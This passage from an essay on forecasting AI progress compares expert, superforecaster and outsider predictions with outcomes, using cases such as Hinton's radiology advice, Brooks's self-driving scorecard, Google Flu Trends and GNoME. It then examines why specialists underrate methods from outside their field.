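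The panel rates technologies on a scale of social impact where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

The panel also forecast a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the longest software tasks that a model can complete with 80 per cent success, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. The record had risen by 1.6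 hours in eighteen days, while the median expert had expected a rise of 1.9 hours over more than eight months.

Their forecasts were also hard to reconcile with each other. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December takes a little over one doubling in eight months. At that pace AI would reach eight hours around autumn 2027, but the median expert put the date for a 50% chance of that at 2030. Both forecasts can be right only if progress slows sharply after 2026. The superforecasters said 2028, which fits their own December forecast better.

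The experts and superforecasters were asked when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform highly skilled professionals at nearly all desk work at a reasonable cost. The experts' median answer, assuming this happens this century, was 2050. The superforecasters said 2047. In the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition of "advanced AI", the superforecasters had said 2060 and the domain experts 2046. The definitions and participants differ, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but the superforecasters no longer gave the later date.

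### What kind of knowledge helped

Knowing about AI helped with forecasting it in 2022, when domain experts gave the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But biologists' knowledge of their own field did not help them forecast what AI would do in it. Specialists who do not follow AI closely therefore seem to have no advantage over good generalists, and in the laboratory trial the generalists did better. The Riemann forecasts fit this pattern, since nobody doubted that number theorists understood the problem.

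Specialists' and generalists' forecasts were usually closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. Both groups thought Olympiad gold in 2025 very unlikely, predicted the virology result would come after 2030, and expected too much of novices using language models. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have corrected any of these errors, because both groups were wrong in the same direction.

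In Hanson's survey and the 2016 survey, researchers with long experience in one subfield tended to expect longer waits. The most accurate forecasters of 2025 benchmark scores were mostly new to AI, but their questions were easier because they were about scores only one year ahead, on tests with a visible trend. None of these studies scored veterans and newcomers on the same questions, so the evidence that experience itself made forecasts worse is only suggestive.

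| Date | Forecasters | Prediction | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2017 | Hanson, from veterans' estimates | Centuries until AI reaches human level in a typical subfield | Far too slow for language; closer for robotic grasping |
| 2016 | Machine learning researchers, by AI Impacts' extrapolation | A wait of 24 years (under ten years in the subfield) or 142 (twenty or more) | Open |
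| 2022 | Domain experts | 8.6 per cent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | It happened |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3 per cent chance of the same | It happened |
| Before April 2025 | Biology experts and generalists | AI matches the best team of virologists on a test after 2030 | Timing error of more than five years |
| About the start of 2025 | 421 respondents, mostly new to AI | 40 per cent on FrontierMath; $16 billion revenue rate | 40.7 per cent; $30.4 billion |
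| 2025 | Virologists | 40 per cent of novices with AI finish three laboratory tasks | 5.2 per cent |
| 2025 | Superforecasters | 16 per cent of the same group | 5.2 per cent |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP, median expert | AI completes 3.4-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

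## When were the specialists right and the outsiders wrong?

Geoffrey Hinton's team won the ImageNet contest in 2012, when most vision researchers thought neural networks could not compete. In 2016 he predicted that deep learning would soon outperform radiologists and said that people should stop training them, which was bad advice. Specialists also had the stronger case on self-driving cars, flu tracking and new materials, though they were seldom right on every point.

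### Hinton and the radiologists

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton compared radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans, to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. He said people should stop training new ones because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Inside Story prints the rest of the remark, which people often leave out: "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two well-known AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

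Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, and they fared differently. Hinton gave his prediction a deadline of 2021, or 2026 at the latest, but did not say what deep learning would do better than radiologists. If he meant reading images, he was roughly right by the later date, since AI now matches or exceeds doctors' performance, according to Knowable Magazine. About three quarters of the AI medical devices that the US regulator has authorised are for radiology.

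The advice was wrong. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016, and the American College of Radiology expects the national supply to grow by another 26 per cent over 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The US government projects that radiology jobs will grow by 5 per cent from 2024 to 2034, against 3 per cent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which does not suggest a surplus.

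Radiologists knew that their job involves more than reading scans. They decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with older scans and the medical history, discuss it with surgeons, take tissue samples under image guidance, and answer for mistakes. They also knew that doctors were ordering more scans for an ageing population. In 2019 Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, predicted that radiologists who used AI would replace those who did not.

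An invented example shows how much the rest of the job matters. Suppose a country with 1,000 radiologists stops training new ones and 3 per cent retire each year, so that 737 are left after ten years. If the need for scans grows by 2 per cent a year, there will by then be work for 1,219, and each remaining radiologist will have to do 65 per cent more. If reading images takes 40 per cent of their time, a program that halves the reading time frees 20 per cent of the day, enough for 25 per cent more patients. A program that does all the reading, without anyone checking it, allows 67 per cent more. That would be just enough to meet the need, but the program would have to be far better than the one Hinton had described.

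Hinton now says that he was right about the general direction but that AI makes radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" instead of replacing them, according to The Decoder. This is close to what Langlotz said, but it came too late for anyone who had acted on Hinton's original advice. A doctor who wrote about that advice in The New Republic in 2024 was a third-year undergraduate when Hinton gave it, and was in the second year of specialist training when the article appeared.

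### Self-driving cars and Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has worked in AI and robotics since 1976 and co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year, some also have a "by" date, and a few are labeled "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

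Brooks was responding to optimistic forecasts about self-driving cars. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews twenty that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some of them by 2018, and none of the eighteen had come true. The executives employed many excellent engineers, so they were not simply outsiders, but they also had a financial reason to be optimistic because they were selling cars and shares. Brooks chose the twenty forecasts himself and may have picked the boldest.

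Brooks himself forecast that no driverless taxi service would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, Google's sister company, served five cities at the end of 2025 and planned to double that in 2026. Even if it did, it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. In mid-2026 he marked the forecast as correct eighteen months early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, noting that Waymo had just withdrawn its cars from freeways after several safety incidents.

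He understood that a good demonstration is weak evidence of how fast a technology will spread. He argues that people confuse research ideas, publicity, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy, which move at different speeds. He also knew that many odd situations come up on a street. In November 2025 he had to block a Waymo three times, at first by walking straight at it, to stop it from squeezing past a delivery truck outside his house. A nine-foot load was sticking out of the back of the truck, and the car had apparently not detected the driver.

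Waymo's cars request advice from remote staff when their software is uncertain. If each car needs one minute of help every half hour, one person can look after thirty cars, but if something makes every car need that help every five minutes, the same person can look after only five. A similar surge happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested confirmation at once that replies came late and stationary cars blocked junctions.

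Brooks also made mistakes. He predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major US city, even within a limited area. By his own account, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this" by the start of 2025, "8 years earlier than I predicted". He has not marked the prediction wrong, because people help the cars remotely and the cars do not always stop exactly where passengers ask. But in his mid-2026 update he decided that services with remote help count towards the 50-city forecast, and by that standard the 2032 forecast failed.

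He also predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction, though he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be. He was right about the date, but because large language models are themselves deep networks, he was at best half right that the advance would come from beyond deep learning.

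Some of Rodney Brooks's predictions were also easy to get right because of how he phrased them. "No earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before then, and someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every new technology would rarely be wrong. His "by" dates were harder to get right, and they were sometimes too optimistic. He expected regular weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, but both companies that offered such flights have paused them. He says he was a little too optimistic overall, although readers in 2018 had thought him a pessimist.

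Sceptics could also declare victory too soon. In January 2024, after the authorities had ordered some robotaxis off the streets, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the doubters as "ultimately validated" and quoted a warning from Brooks that another AI winter might be near. One operator, Cruise, did close that year, but Waymo was running about 1,800 cars in five cities by August 2025.

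### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness (fever with a cough or sore throat) to estimate how much flu is circulating. Its figures take one to two weeks to arrive. In November 2008, Google began publishing its own estimates, based on people's searches, within about a day of the end of each week.

Its engineers took the 50 million most common searches from 2003 to 2007 and had a computer find those that rose and fell most closely with the CDC's figures. They kept the best 45 and fitted the equation

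ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × ln(Q/(1 − Q))

Here *P* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness and *Q* is the share of searches that match the 45 terms. The computer fitted *a* and *b* to past data. Early reports put the result's accuracy at 97 per cent, according to *Social media*, a review of outbreak tracking.

The system then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, calculate that it detected about 3 per cent of that wave's extra illness. Google rebuilt the model in September 2009, and the new version tracked the autumn wave much better. But in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates peaked at 10.6 per cent of doctor visits, three weeks after the true peak of 6.1 per cent. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

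The original model accounted for 91 per cent of the week-to-week variation in the national figures during the years used to build it, but only 64 per cent afterwards. For New York City, the share fell from 89 per cent to 3 per cent, though the model produced estimates only for the whole state.

Google's engineers had billions of searches but only 1,152 CDC data points to match them against, so they had less data than it seemed. If one unrelated search term in a million followed such a short series by chance, 50 million terms would include about 50 false matches, more than the 45 terms the engineers kept. Many things besides flu peak in winter, and the engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand. People also search for flu because it is in the news, and Google kept changing its search engine in ways that changed what people typed.

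Epidemiologists had objected to Google Flu Trends before its worst failure. In April 2011, Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues pointed out in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* that flu-like illness does not necessarily track infection with the flu virus, since other viruses cause the same symptoms. They were right, but the failure in 2012 was a different problem, because the model then failed to estimate even flu-like illness. The two sides were not entirely separate. Ashley Fowlkes of the CDC helped to write that paper, and she also worked with Google staff to check the rebuilt model for *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011).

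Google searches did contain some information about flu. From 2011 to 2013, Google's estimate had an average error of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from old CDC figures and 0.23 for the two combined. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Twitter*, who had severely criticised the system, stress that its problems are not inherent in the use of very large data sets. Google's mistake was to offer searches as a stand-alone measure when it could have used the specialists' slower figures to correct them.

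### New materials from GNoME and the A-Lab

In November 2023 Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a neural network called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them predicted to be stable. In the same issue, a group led by Gerbrand Ceder at Berkeley described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Both teams included materials scientists. The critics were mostly chemists who specialize in making and identifying new solids.

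A compound counts as stable in such calculations if no mixture of other known compounds with the same proportions of atoms has lower energy. Suppose a compound AB has an energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom, and A₃B and AB₃ both have −0.9. An equal mixture of A₃B and AB₃ has the same proportions of atoms as AB and averages −0.9, so AB is stable by 0.1. If someone later finds a form of AB₃ at −1.3, the mixture averages −1.1 and AB is no longer stable.

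These calculations usually assume a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. Chemists heat their ingredients in a furnace, where two similar metals often scatter at random over the same positions. At 1,300 kelvin this disorder lowers the energy by about 0.08 electronvolts (*kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant) for each position that two metals share equally. That can outweigh the small advantage of an ordered arrangement.

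Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded in early 2024 that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two thirds of its successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. The software had looked for the ordered version and accepted a poor match. The X-ray patterns of ordered and disordered crystals can differ by only a few faint peaks, which an experienced chemist knows to check.

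Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied a sample of GNoME's list and found little that was new, credible and useful at once. Many entries were slight variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce to be practical. They also objected to calling the entries "materials", a word they would reserve for substances with a demonstrated use.

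DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that other laboratories had already made hundreds of the predicted compounds. Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the A-Lab's software, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Both replies have some merit, since GNoME's list may still help chemists decide what to try, and a robot that mixes and heats powders without supervision is useful even if it mislabels the product. But neither supports the claim of 41 new compounds. Materials researchers had no blind contest like the one for proteins that could settle the dispute.

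### Counting the claims that failed

Someone could use these four cases to argue for trusting specialists, or use Go, proteins and the Riemann hypothesis to argue against it. Either argument would suffer from a selection effect, a distortion that arises when people remember or record some cases more than others.

Suppose outsiders claim 100 times that their method will solve another field's problem within ten years, and five of them succeed. Specialists reject 90 claims, including four of the five that succeed. Years later, people remember all five successes and three spectacular failures.

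| Invented claims | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Rejected by specialists | 4 | 86 | 4% |
| Accepted by specialists | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Remembered later | 5 | 3 | 63% |

The specialists were right in 86 of their 90 rejections, and a claim they accepted was more than twice as likely to succeed as one they rejected. A historian who has only the last row, which lists the five successes, will conclude that outsiders are usually right. Because specialists misjudged four of those five, the historian may also infer that their rejections are worthless. But the list leaves out the other 95 claims, so it gives no idea how far to trust the next one.

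Nobody has the real numbers for the table. A first step would be to record claims when people make them, as Brooks did with his own predictions.

### Ballantyne on trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2018) asks when experts may confidently judge matters outside their own field. He defines expertise as having enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Experts trespass when they pass judgement on another field while lacking either. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C against cancer and colds. Medical trials did not support his claims.

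Ballantyne considers three excuses that trespassers may give, which are that the other field has no relevant evidence, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. He thinks each is valid only in rare cases. He spends longest on the third, because psychologists have found that skills transfer poorly between unlike settings. In one study, Brazilian children who could do sums while selling food in the street failed at similar sums on paper. Experts with no record of good judgement in the new field therefore have little reason to assume that their skills carry over. People who know little about a subject are also bad at noticing how little they know.

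Ballantyne objects to confident opinions on another field's questions, and Hinton's advice fits that description well. Hinton had an outstanding record in neural networks but none in forecasting how hospitals hire doctors. The objection does not apply to DeepMind's entry in the protein contest, because Ballantyne does not object to investigating another field's questions. DeepMind also earned a record in the new field by putting its program through a blind test.

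The argument also applies to specialists. Whether AI will replace radiologists depends on machine learning, medicine and the economics of hospitals, and no profession is expert in all three. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized". A radiologist who said in 2016 that no program would ever read a scan properly would have been trespassing as much as Hinton was. Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require trespassing, and he recommends working with people from the other fields.

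Other philosophers are more lenient. *Friend or Foe?* argues that some major discoveries would have been impossible without trespassers. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but almost always lack a sense of when and to whom to defer, which comes from long experience in a field. The A-Lab's critics had that kind of experience with X-ray patterns.

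### Clear scores and messy work

Outsiders seem to be right where there is a clear score and plenty of data, and specialists where a method has to work in messy conditions. Go and protein structure fit this pattern. Radiology fits both parts of it, since Hinton was roughly right about how well AI would read images but wrong about what would happen to radiologists' jobs. The pattern also fits a trial in which language models that did well on tests failed to make novices significantly better at laboratory work.

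Google Flu Trends failed even though it had billions of searches and an official figure to match every week. GNoME also had a large database of known crystals and a numerical score. In both cases, though, the score was a stand-in for what people wanted to know. The flu model was scored on how well it fitted past winters, and GNoME's score was a calculated energy, not a measurement of a physical sample. By contrast, the protein contest compared predictions with measured shapes, and Go programs were judged on whether they won. It also matters whether conditions stay the same, as the rules of Go do and the public's searches did not.

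A better rule is that outsiders do well when the score measures the actual goal and the conditions of use resemble those of training. The rule has exceptions. Waymo reached San Francisco years before Brooks expected, even though streets are messy and self-driving has no agreed score. AI companies' revenue in 2025 also grew far faster than forecasters expected, even though selling software to businesses is messy.

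A rule that fits a dozen known outcomes is easy to find, so this one needs testing on open questions. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. No standard score for handling everyday objects is as widely accepted as the protein contest's was, and recordings of touch are scarce. By this rule, he is more likely to be right than the companies that promise household robots within a few years.

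| Date | Speaker | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Google | Searches give fast, reliable estimates of flu | Fast, but badly wrong in 2009 and 2012–13 |
| April 2011 | Ortiz and colleagues | Flu-like illness need not track flu infection | Right, though not the cause of the later failure |
| 2016 | Hinton | Deep learning will do better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | Roughly right for reading images |
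| 2016 | Hinton | Stop training radiologists | Wrong: their numbers grew |
| By 2017 | Company executives | Eighteen self-driving milestones by 2025 | None met |
| January 2018 | Brooks | No driverless taxis in 50 big US cities before 2028 | Almost certainly right |
| January 2018 | Brooks | No driverless taxi with free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | Timing error of about eight years, if remote help is allowed |
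| November 2023 | A-Lab team | 41 new compounds in 17 days | Chemists who rechecked the data found none that was new |

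## Why do specialists miss methods from outside their field?

Specialists are probably right about most of the outside methods they reject. But the vision researchers who doubted neural networks before 2012 and the protein scientists whom DeepMind surprised in 2020 knew their problems thoroughly, so ignorance of the subject cannot explain their mistakes. Five other explanations are plausible: specialists expect future progress to match the pace of their own method, assume that what makes a problem hard for their method makes it hard for any method, overlook inputs that are growing outside their field, judge newcomers by the field's own standards, and have careers and status at stake. Several of these can be true at once, and each fails to fit at least one well-documented case.

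### The pace of their own method

A researcher naturally forecasts progress on a problem from the rate at which her own method improves. Suppose her programs get 25 per cent of answers wrong and improve by one point a year, so she expects to reach 10 per cent in fifteen years. A method from another field gets 80 per cent wrong, but its error falls by a third every year. After three years it still does worse than hers, at 24 per cent against 22, and she can truthfully say that it has never matched the established approach. A year later it is ahead, at 16 per cent against 21, and it passes 10 per cent during its sixth year. Her forecast was correct for her own method, but the other method reached 10 per cent about nine years earlier.

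AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast for protein structure prediction is the clearest real example. By 2020 the academic groups were about where he had expected, but DeepMind was far ahead. Extrapolating from the best results by any group is safer, because they include any outside method that already competes. An interviewer at Epoch AI correctly forecast FrontierMath scores this way in late 2025. But this approach fails when the new method has not yet entered. Extrapolating from the ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 gave an error rate of about 23 per cent for 2012, while the actual winner's rate was 15.3 per cent.

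Kenneth Church suggested in 2011 that language research might return to reasoning from principles, which does not fit this explanation. He would have been right if he had instead predicted that his own statistical methods would keep improving.

### What makes a problem look hard

A circle with a radius of 5 has the equation x² + y² = 25 if one measures positions across and up, but just r = 5 if one measures distance and angle from the centre. A vertical line is simpler in the first system, where it can be written as x = 3, than in the second, where the same line is r = 3/cos θ. Someone who knows only one of the systems will find one of the shapes awkward to describe, and may think the difficulty comes from the shape rather than the system.

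*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) borrows the comparison of the two systems to explain why outsiders sometimes solve what insiders cannot. It also describes how, in 1714, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude at sea. By its account, Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, asserted that only astronomical methods could work. Astronomers saw longitude as a problem about the sky, but the answer came from John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker, who built a clock that kept good time on a ship. Because the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, a sailor who knows the time at home when the sun is highest above the ship can work out how far east or west he has gone.

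Similarly, Go looked hard in 1997 because the kind of search that had won at chess did not work well on it. The features of Go that made that search fail were much less of an obstacle to networks that learned from games.

Jeppesen and Lakhani studied InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solving scientific problems. The companies' own laboratories had already tried and failed to solve most of them. The site showed 166 problems from 26 firms to as many as 80,000 registered scientists, who solved 49 of them. The researchers asked people who had submitted solutions to rate, from 1 to 7, how far the problem lay from their own expertise, and 320 gave complete answers. Each additional point of distance raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent, after allowing for the hours people had put in. The standard error was 1.7, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance.

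The study is weaker evidence for outsiders than it seems. Companies posted problems that insiders had failed to solve, so the insiders' usual methods had already been tried. Only 39 of the 320 respondents were winners, and all respondents rated for themselves how far the problem was from their own field. Most outsiders also failed, since only 59 of the 993 people who submitted solutions won. Respondents with fewer scientific interests did slightly better than those with many, which suggests that the typical winner was a specialist in another field rather than a generalist. In one case, a physicist used electromagnetism to solve what a company had thought was a chemical engineering problem.

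Terence Tao and Daniel Litt, who doubted AI in 2024 and 2025, mostly considered what made number theory hard for AI models rather than what made it hard for number theorists. They were looking at the right method, but they still expected AI to take much longer than it did.

### Computing power and data that grow elsewhere

The best-known statement of this explanation is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that throughout seventy years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of computing power have beaten methods based on human knowledge "by a large margin". He blames an assumption that most researchers make but seldom state, that the computing power available to them is constant. If it were, adding knowledge of the subject would be one of the only ways to improve a program. In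 fact computing gets exponentially cheaper, and vastly more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows 2.8-fold during a three-year project. The computing used by the largest machine learning projects grew much faster, because companies also spent more. By one published estimate, it rose 300,000-fold in about six years up to 2019. At a steady rate, that is about 550-fold (the square root of 300,000) in three years. A doctoral student who spent those three years improving hand-written rules could finish and find that a crude method with 550 times the computing worked better.

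Sutton describes a cycle that begins when researchers build what they know into their programs. This always helps at first and is "personally satisfying to the researcher", but the gains eventually level off, and the added knowledge can even hinder further progress. Then somebody makes a breakthrough with large-scale search or learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recalls that many chess researchers who had tried to program human understanding were dismayed by Deep Blue's victory in 1997. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

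One of several serious objections to Sutton's essay is that the winning programs do contain human knowledge. Sutton himself acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. Convolution rests on the human insight that an edge is the same kind of thing wherever it appears in a picture. AlphaFold 2 relied on the biologists' idea that related proteins in different species carry evidence about their shape. The history fits a milder lesson better, which is to build in a few broad assumptions and let the program learn the details.

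Another objection is that computing power needs data to learn from. A Go program can produce its own training games because the rules are exact, but nobody can generate real photographs, protein shapes or past weather that way. Neural networks did poorly at recognising objects until people had labelled enough pictures, and robots still lag at grasping although computing has become much cheaper. Sutton mentions huge training sets only in passing. A forecaster who looked only at computing power would have expected AI to improve at language and grasping together.

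Sutton also chose his cases after the results were known. He leaves out general methods that had plenty of computing power and failed, such as the one behind Google's 2008 flu estimates.

The most damaging objection to using Sutton's lesson for forecasting is that it gives no date. Sutton grants that human knowledge wins in the short term, but the short term can be long. Physical models gave the best weather forecasts for decades before learned models rivalled them in 2022. "Computation will win in the end" could have been true all that time without helping anyone decide what to fund. To turn it into a forecast, someone has to estimate how much computing the problem needs. Feng-hsiung Hsu in effect did this for Go in 2007, and he was about right on the date but wrong about the method.

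Language researchers had heard the argument by 2022 and mostly rejected it. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes translation. The survey ran in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT. The 327 people whose answers it reports had each co-written at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, and were about 5 per cent of everyone who qualified. They said whether they agreed with each statement and guessed how many of their colleagues would.

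| Statement | Agreed (%) | Average guess (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for practically any important problem in the field | 17 | 47 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72 | 58 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88 | 65 |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82 | 53 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51 | 49 |

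The survey's largest gap was on scaling. Half of the respondents also thought that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, such as diagrams of grammar, and 61 per cent thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would draw on recent linguistics or cognitive science.

The 17 per cent does not show that the other 83 per cent were wrong, because the statement covered practically every important problem and allowed only established techniques. A person could reject it and still expect scaling to achieve a great deal. The sample also leaned towards Americans, academics and Twitter users. But the general expectation that the field would turn back towards linguistics has done badly, as large language models have since taken over one task after another with very little linguistics built in. The respondents knew about scaling. They thought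 nearly half of their colleagues believed in it, and most of them still disagreed, so following the crowd cannot explain their view.

Weather forecasting in 2021 fits this explanation worst. Schultz and colleagues thought that fundamental breakthroughs were still necessary, but they worked at a supercomputing centre and almost certainly knew that computers were getting faster. Money and data were not the obstacle either, since Ryan Keisler trained his successful model a year later for about $370 on a public archive.

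### The field's own standards

Newcomers to a field often offer a better score without an explanation. Hostile reviewers criticized IBM's translation method for this in 1988 and a learned vision system in 2012. Similarly, nearly nine in ten language researchers in 2022 thought their field focused too much on benchmark scores. Some distrust is healthy because a score can be a poor measure of the real goal, but that distrust also makes it easy to dismiss a newcomer whose only argument is the score.

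*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested how experts grade unfamiliar ideas, using the first stage of a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system. The school's 142 leading researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, giving 2,130 scores. Roughly a third of the researchers had published on these diseases, a third had not but had co-authors who had, and a third had no such publications or co-authors. The organisers kept applicants and evaluators anonymous to one another.

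A librarian assigned each proposal keywords from the standard medical list. The researchers used these to measure the distance between the proposal and the evaluator's own papers, and the proposal's novelty, which was the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. A proposal with 12 keywords has 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs, so if 33 of them are new, its novelty is 50%.

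The most novel proposals got markedly lower scores. A straight line fitted to the data drops by 2.67 points from the least to the most novel, but the actual decline was less steady. Scores rose with novelty up to a point, and nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. The analysis covers only the 689 scores for proposals from inside the university, because the researchers lacked background data on the other applicants.

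Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. The nearest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the farthest, and because the assignment was random, distance itself must have caused the difference. Specialists were probably harsher on familiar work because they could see more of its faults. If they were simply protecting their territory from outsiders, one might expect them to favour it.

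Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs of self-interest among evaluators and found none. Senior and junior evaluators behaved alike. Novel proposals close to an evaluator's own work were the most likely to threaten it, but they got no extra penalty. The researchers think evaluators misread very new ideas because they interpret them with knowledge that no longer applies, but they could not rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. Since most ambitious claims fail, some of the penalty for novelty was probably deserved.

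Specialists can misjudge an outside method even when their field's standards favour outsiders. Protein science already had a contest that graded programs by accuracy alone, yet AlQuraishi expected the solution about two years later than it came. Jitendra Malik's change of mind after the 2012 contest showed that vision researchers also had standards a newcomer could meet.

### Careers and status

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Several studies since the 1970s have tested whether established scientists accept new theories more slowly than younger ones, and found little evidence that they do. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) instead studied who works in a field after its star scientist dies.

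"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. An algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts found papers on the same narrow topics as those each scientist published in their last five years of life. This gave 3,076 small subfields, which the study compared with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around similar scientists who were still alive.

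After a star's death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. After five years, the rise had made up for the fall. Most of the new papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas and cited work from elsewhere. The increase was concentrated among papers that later became influential.

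| Later citations, compared with all papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators (%) |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3 |
| Second quarter | +1 |
| Third quarter | +3 |
| Top quarter, except the top 5 per cent | +13 |
| Top 5 per cent, except the top 1 per cent | +26 |
| Top 1 per cent | +38 |

The small changes in the first three rows could be chance. The others are too large for that.

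The stars had not kept people out by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 had been sitting on grant review panels at the National Institutes of Health, the main funder, and another three had been journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 per cent where the star had been among the more highly cited, and by only 4 per cent where the star had not. Entry also seemed weaker where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, though those estimates are imprecise.

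The study counts papers, not forecasts, so it supports the explanation only indirectly. If potential entrants stay away from a field with a powerful leader, its specialists encounter fewer outside methods and have less chance to judge them well. The entrants shifted effort from other subfields rather than publishing more in total, and their papers seldom overturned the field's existing beliefs. The results may not carry over to computer science, where a small group can test an idea on a public benchmark without entering another group's field.

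The 2022 language survey gives slight evidence that self-interest matters in that field too. Respondents who thought private companies had too much influence also tended to think the field focused too much on scale (a correlation of 0.43). About 80 per cent of academics thought the companies had too much influence, compared with 58 per cent of people in industry. University researchers who cannot afford to train the largest models have a reason to hope that the field can progress without them. But they may also be right about the companies, and the correlation cannot show how much of their opinion comes from self-interest.

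Self-interest does not easily explain what Jelinek's group at IBM expected. Its members had staked their careers on statistics, which should have made them overconfident in their own method, but they expected grammar-based methods to do better.

### Which explanations also apply to generalists

Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics suggest that careers and professional taste are not the main reasons specialists miss outside methods. Superforecasters have no method to defend and no students to place, yet in 2022 they gave AI an even lower chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 than AI experts did. In 2025, superforecasters, experts and the public gave similar odds on the Millennium problems.

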